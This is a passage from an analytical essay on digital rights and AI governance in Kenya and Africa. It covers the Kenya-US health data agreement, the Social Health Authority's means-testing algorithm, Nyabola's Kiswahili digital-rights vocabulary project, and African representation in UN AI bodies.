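Kenya's High Court blocked the agreement on 19 December 2025. The Court of Appeal lifted the order on 12 May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. Capital FM's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026) reports that the judges feared patients would die if treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria stopped. The government had said the programmes served about 1.4 million Kenyans. The judges did not decide whether the agreement was lawful, and the objections about privacy and Parliament's role remain open. The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reports that in late November, while the privacy case continued, the American envoy, Carla Benini, said the patient data was anonymised.

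Anonymising data protects individual patients, if it works. It does not settle who may develop drugs from the samples, or whether Kenyans will be able to afford those drugs. It also does not give patients a choice, since someone who depends on HIV medicine can hardly leave the programme that supplies it.

Of the three disputes, this one is the strongest case for the word "colonial", because a powerful state is asking for biological material and data from a poorer one that cannot easily replace the aid it receives. But Kenya is not powerless, and it gets medicines in return. Zimbabwe withdrew from similar talks, and its government spokesman warned of aid being used for "strategic extraction". Kenya's government could also have refused, though its patients would have suffered.

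### The algorithm that sets insurance premiums

The Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced Kenya's old health-insurance fund in October 2024. Registration is compulsory, and contributions depend on income. But 83 per cent of workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable income records. The authority therefore estimates a household's means by asking about things such as its toilet, roof and radio, a method economists call proxy means testing.

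Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian to rebuild the model from documents they obtained through an access-to-information request. It is a linear regression with 43 variables. The authority fitted it to a 2021 survey of 17,000 Kenyan households, with separate versions for urban and rural areas. The model weights each answer and adds up the results to predict the logarithm of a household's spending per person. The premium is 2.75 per cent of the estimated income.

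Regression estimates cluster towards the average, so poor households look richer than they are and rich ones look poorer. The rural version explains only 46 per cent of the variation in spending, so a household one standard deviation below the average will typically get an estimate less than half a standard deviation below it, and therefore too high a bill. In the journalists' test, the rebuilt model overestimated the spending of 80 per cent of the poorest households. That model may differ from the live system, because the authority did not disclose the weights and could have adjusted the system later. The authority says its tool is fairer than the old system and protects low-income households, according to People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after exposé* (2026).

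Just before the launch, the consultancy IDinsight warned the government that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and that the survey contained very little data from the poorest areas. The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), the main investigation, also quotes David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design. He said the government chose to assess the rich correctly even if this meant overcharging the poor, because a rich person with a low bill would never complain, while a poor person with a high one could appeal.

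The case weakens the idea that local data will make AI work for Kenyans. The authority used a Kenyan survey, but the model failed many of the poorest, partly because the survey missed some people and partly because of the method itself. *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem* (2026), a study of how Kenya identifies people who need subsidies, found similar concern that the method misses local ideas of poverty.

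"Colonialism" explains less here than in the American agreement. Foreign institutions did help spread the method. A World Bank economist helped formalise it in the 1990s, and according to the development economist Stephen Kidd, quoted in iAfrica, governments have often had to adopt it to receive the Bank's loans. Khaoya worked for an American-funded consultancy. But a source told the journalists that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had warned about using the system in Kenya, and other sources said the pressure to launch came from high in the Kenyan government. The premiums go to a Kenyan public insurer and pay for Kenyans' treatment.

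Nyabola's 2024 definition of a colonial policy, as one that treats people as material and ignores how they live, fits this case better than her earlier definition, which was about outsiders. An engineer who worked on the model said that the government asked whether it could have "a higher yield". Even so, most of the facts can be explained more simply by a government that was in a hurry, needed money from people whose incomes it did not know, and accepted errors that hurt those least able to protest. The old flat fee of 500 shillings a month was also hard on the poorest, so the unfairness did not begin with the algorithm.

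The scheme has still grown. President William Ruto put registration at 33.7 million in November 2026, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). But three months earlier, only 5 million of the 32.2 million members were paying premiums, Kahenda reports in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*.

Nyabola's insistence on human intervention is more useful here than the language of colonialism, if the intervention comes in time. The Elephant describes the case of Peris Nduta, a Nairobi washerwoman who registered only after badly breaking her leg. The hospital told her to pay 7,800 shillings, a full year's premium, before an operation. Her friends raised less than half, and she went home and waited another week for surgery. A right to appeal would have helped her only if someone at the hospital could have corrected the bill that day.

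## Who writes the rules: Kiswahili terms, African law and international forums

The Kenyans who campaigned against Huduma Namba in 2019 struggled to explain their objections in Kiswahili. The language had an accepted term for "data" but none for "privacy" or "surveillance", so activists used the English words in Kiswahili sentences, such as "ni muhimu sana kulinda privacy yako" ("it is very important to protect your privacy"). Nyabola told Jovanovic Padejski, in *Breaking the Language Barrier on Digital Rights in Africa*, that the circle of activists was not growing and that she kept wondering where everyone else was.

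She started the Kiswahili Digital Rights Project to supply the missing words. Kiswahili was a natural place to begin because about 140 million people speak it, it is an official language in Kenya and Tanzania, and speakers of related African languages can adapt its words more easily than English ones.

### Making the words

Stanford University funded the project from December 2020. According to Quartz's *Kiswahili tech terms are pushing for digital rights in Africa*, the linguist Kimani Njogu spent a year leading online workshops with Kiswahili scholars, journalists and experts in online terminology. They defined each English term and looked for a Kiswahili equivalent. At the 2022 panel transcribed by Magallanes Blanco and colleagues, Nyabola described three ways of finding one.

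The group based some terms on existing Kiswahili words. For surveillance, it started from *kudoea*, which Nyabola translates as "to covet", and arrived at *udokezi*. Her essay on the project, *What Will Be the Language of Our Digital Future?* in The Nation, spells the word *udukizi* and explains it as watching people to influence their behaviour. The essay's spelling may be more reliable, because the other comes from the transcript of a talk. On either explanation, the word implies criticism of surveillance, which helps campaigners but could be awkward in a law that lets police watch a suspect with a judge's permission.

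Other terms are English words with altered sounds, a kind of borrowing called *utohozi*. "Algorithm" became *algoridhimu*, which people who know the English word can still recognise. Where neither method worked, the group coined a word or adopted one that someone else had coined. Nyabola's example is *nyavuti*, for "program", which Tanzanians had already established but few people used. The project's terms also include *ughushi mbizi* for deepfakes and *ukeraji mtandaoni* for trolling.

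The finished list had 52 terms, which the project printed on playing cards so that young people would learn them while playing. Nyabola said 54 at the panel, perhaps because a pack usually includes two jokers. *Digital Rights Projects*, by the Kiswahili Digital Rights Project, also describes a Kiswahili science fiction prize, with $1,000 for the winner, that encouraged writers to use the new vocabulary. In *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, Nyabola reports that 54 teachers attended workshops and that Amnesty Kenya took some of the material into schools. By December 2022, others were working on versions in Somali and isiZulu.

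She had less luck with the press. Taifa Leo, Kenya's main Kiswahili newspaper, published her article about political parties registering people as members without their consent. The paper then stopped replying to her, although she had offered to write for free, and she does not know why.

Njogu told Quartz that a term is only useful if people use it. Nyabola's published figures cover how widely the project distributed the words, but not how many Kenyans have adopted them. She planned further workshops to find out how well the method worked.

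### Can people defend a right they cannot name?

In *Citizenship, language and digital rights*, an article in the journal Foresight, Nyabola (2024) argues that depending on English weakens the defence of digital rights, because the English terms have no roots in the lives of Kiswahili speakers. She also writes, in her paper on Ngugi and Mazrui, that "people cannot organize to defend rights that they do not understand". That paper draws on the Kenyan novelist Ngugi wa Thiong'o, who argued that colonisers imposed their languages to reorganise the societies they ruled.

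Nyabola's best evidence is a 2018 study by Rachael Odhiambo and Maurice Mars, in which Kenyan patients could not give informed consent to telemedicine because the key terms did not exist in Kiswahili. When she wrote, Kenya's 2010 constitution and its Data Protection Act also had no official Kiswahili translations. Mobile phone companies, by contrast, let customers send money in Kiswahili from the start, and Nyabola thinks this helped mobile money succeed. In The Nation, she complains that translating financial terms but not rights treats Africans as "valuable only as markets".

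Still, "cannot" is too strong, because the lawsuit against Huduma Namba succeeded even though the campaign depended on English. A few lawyers can win a case that way, but a mass movement needs more people to understand the issue. Kenya had such a movement in June 2024, when young people led huge protests against a tax bill. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu 2026), a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, describes a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause. Activists also used AI to translate information into Kenya's many languages. This is consistent with Nyabola's argument, since the protests were about taxes, for which Kiswahili has an ordinary word. But the protests also weaken the contrast she draws between technical and social solutions, because translation software helped people to organise.

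Nyabola readily admits that Kiswahili has its own history of domination. Some people asked her why she had not used Sheng', the urban mixture of languages that she calls Kenya's real lingua franca. Kathleen Siminyu, a machine-learning researcher on the same panel, said that missionaries chose the dialect on which standard Kiswahili is based without consulting the Swahili people. Njogu's group did include speakers of several dialects and of Sheng', but a list in standard Kiswahili will still be easiest for people who learned that version well at school.

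### Leapfrogging and the water bearers

Nyabola's view of AI follows from the same concern about who gets to take part. Many enthusiasts hope that Africa will "leapfrog", or skip stages of development, as it did when millions of people got mobile phones without having had a landline. She told The Republic (2025) that leapfrogging is a "magic wand" rather than a strategy.

Countries can sometimes skip a stage of technological development, as they did with mobile phones. But AI needs electricity and an internet connection, so a farmer with neither cannot use an AI adviser on her phone. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, reports that 36 per cent of Africans use the internet and that 53 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity.

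Nyabola asked The Republic to imagine an AI system designed by someone who has to walk 35 kilometres for two litres of drinking water. For that designer, she said, "water is not going to be an afterthought". The data centres that run AI systems can use large amounts of water for cooling, and rural African women, whom she calls the "water bearers", have no part in designing those systems.

The example is persuasive about priorities, but the interview's further claim that these women bear the heaviest environmental burden of AI needs more support. Africa has very few of the world's data centres, so most of the water that data centres use comes from outside the continent. The claim would be stronger if it concerned a particular data centre in a dry part of Kenya or rested on AI's contribution to climate change.

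When she gave the interview, Nyabola had spent three years working on an African feminist philosophy for regulating digital technology. In her 2026 chapter on social media, she argues that every approach to regulation rests on a philosophy, even if nobody names it. In her view, African governments have regulated social media mainly to protect the state, with little real concern for people's wellbeing. She proposes African feminism as a way to resolve the contradictions that arise when Africans base social media regulation on Western philosophy.

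A test of what this might mean in practice can be inferred from Nyabola's example of the water bearers. Before approving a system, a regulator would ask the people with the least power how it would burden them. An ordinary environmental assessment could cover the water, but it would be less likely to cover whether the women wanted the system at all.

### Nyabola's seat on a UN board

Nyabola has made few public statements about particular AI summits or the UN's new AI bodies. She has said more about exclusion from the work that comes before a summit. In the Stanford interview, she said that funding for technology is concentrated in places such as Silicon Valley and China, so African developers have to make their case to foreign funders in English. She favoured public funding for the technology Africans want. According to the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on her keynote at a 2022 conference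 in Dublin, *Decolonising the Internet* (2022), she called the low spending on content moderation in poorer countries a business decision that had harmed people there.

She has also taken part in international rule-making. In 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed her to a twelve-member board asked to recommend improvements to international cooperation. Four members were African, including co-chair Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the former president of Liberia. The board's recommendations would not be binding, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism*.

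*A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023) is the joint work of the twelve members of the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, including Nyabola. The board proposed a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization, modelled on the UN's commission on the status of women, in which civil society and companies would sit alongside governments. The commission would deal with human rights, data governance and access to technology, and would regularly publish assessments of digital harms, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The board also criticised existing AI initiatives for lacking "meaningful involvement" of low- and middle-income countries, and asked governments to set a timetable for common global standards.

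The board also proposed a non-binding Global Data Compact, which countries could adopt by 2030. The people described by the data would help write its principles, which would give them more control over that data. This is close to what Nyabola asks for. But the board also wanted data with public benefits to move more easily across borders and between companies and governments. The compact would need strong safeguards to prevent the kind of extraction she describes, because an emergency can serve as an excuse to collect data without consent.

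### How absent is Africa?

Africa's absence was clearest in the initiatives that rich countries started. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent non-UN initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them. Only seven countries had joined them all, and no more could have, because one of the initiatives was a statement open only to members of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies.

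Africans are much better represented in the newer UN bodies. According to Tombe and Kilungu, they hold eight of the 40 places on the UN's scientific panel on AI, which was set up to assess the technology's risks and opportunities. That 20 per cent is roughly Africa's share of the world's population, though African countries make up 28 per cent of the UN's members. Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel, as CIO Africa's *Diplomacy in the age of AI* notes. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched an AI commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda as co-chair. Munga calculates that the commission has more policymakers from Africa than from any other region.

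The record at the 2026 summits is harder to judge. France brought Kenya and Egypt into the G7's discussions as partner countries, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Yet the resulting child-safety commitments aimed at a common framework among advanced economies. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was far more open. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). These totals do not show how many participants were African, or whether their contributions changed the outcome.

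The claim that Africa is missing from AI governance is therefore out of date as a general statement. It is more accurate of groups of rich countries, whose meetings Africans attend as guests, and of the companies that decide what to build.

### The African Union's strategy

African governments have also begun to write their own plans. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Munga summarises its aims as building AI capabilities, governing the technology, attracting investment and encouraging cooperation. The strategy prioritises agriculture, health, education and climate change. A 2025 declaration announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund.

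By July 2026 the fund had yet to take off. Governments have made more progress on written policy. Many now have national AI strategies with similar priorities, and Nigeria is also preparing an AI law. Yilma and Wodajo (2026), in *Strategy as governance*, find that these policies put considerable emphasis on what AI could do for Africa's social and economic problems. That emphasis resembles the developmentalism Nyabola criticises in Kenya, although a government that wants better clinics can reasonably ask whether AI would help.

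Implementation is slow outside Africa too. Muriithi (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Being Written. Is Africa Holding the Pen?*, cites a global index in which nearly every government had made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average implementation score was 35 out of 100.

### What is a seat worth without computing power?

A sceptic might say that these seats matter little while other countries own the machines. Tombe and Kilungu put Africa's share of the world's data centres at 2 per cent, and Munga puts its share of their capacity at under 1 per cent. Only 5 per cent of the continent's AI specialists can get the computing power they need. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs of the Geneva dialogue believe that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can govern AI as well as which can build it.

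International bodies also have a poor record of closing such gaps. Munga points to an earlier UN commission on broadband, which issued more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years. It ended in 2025 without meeting its target of getting everyone online, and Africa was furthest behind.

A country can regulate an AI product without being able to make it, though the objection is right about the power to build AI. The Kenyan judge who ordered Worldcoin to delete its iris scans needed a statute and a regulator. Enforcement is harder when a company has no staff or property in the country and could leave without losing much money. African governments would have more leverage if they acted together, which is a good reason for a continental strategy.

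A seat could also be valuable in talks on weapons. Armies have used drones in Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan, and Tombe and Kilungu want the African Union to join the UN talks on weapons that choose their own targets. Countries that will never make such weapons still have a strong interest in banning some of them. But African policymakers mostly discuss the subject in private, so the rest of the world hears little of what they want.

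### Governments and their citizens

A more troubling objection to giving African governments a larger role is that they may use it against their own people. A government can gain sovereignty, the right to make rules on its territory without outside interference, while its citizens lose agency, the ability to decide what technology is for and on what terms they will use it.

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he warned against systems that extract African data and perpetuate "digital neocolonialism". Nyabola might have said much the same. Yet Kenya's government shut down the internet during the 2024 tax protests, as Tombe and Kilungu recount. Networks of new accounts spread pro-government messages with AI-generated pictures of protesters waving Russian flags. The national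 human rights commission recorded 82 detentions after the protests began, and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025. A 2014 law forbids suspects to reveal unusual surveillance methods that the police used in arresting them.

Other governments in the region have done similar things. In *Citizenship, Language and Digital Rights*, Nyabola (2021) recalls that Tanzania shut down social media during the 2020 election to hinder the opposition. She makes the objection herself in her 2026 chapter, where she accuses African states of regulating social media for their own survival. She therefore cannot be satisfied with international meetings that include more ministers and presidents, such as Kagame, who won his last election with 99 per cent of the vote.

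Shutting African governments out of talks in Geneva would not protect their citizens, though, because these governments would still control the police and the telecommunications licences. International rules might restrain them. The UN board on which Nyabola sat wanted countries to consider letting international courts respond to digital threats, including long internet shutdowns that violate human rights. But the governments most likely to order a shutdown would have to agree to give the courts this role.

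It would help more to give places to Africans who do not work for a government. Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures* (2026) set out an African agenda for the Geneva dialogue instead of waiting to respond to other people's. The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted experts on the continent and sent in its own submission. Experts can contradict their ministers, but their lives are still very different from those of the women who carry water. Nyabola warned at the 2022 panel that work on digital rights can become "an insider conversation between people who already have power". To avoid this, delegates would have to take proposals home, explain them in languages people speak, and be willing to return with a different position.

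Many Africans have trouble getting to the meetings. Muriithi, a Kenyan who attended the Geneva dialogue, heard Linda Bonyo of the Lawyers Hub say that more than half of the world's discussions on AI governance take place there, and that Africans face some of the highest visa refusal rates. The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and most Africans will need a visa to attend.
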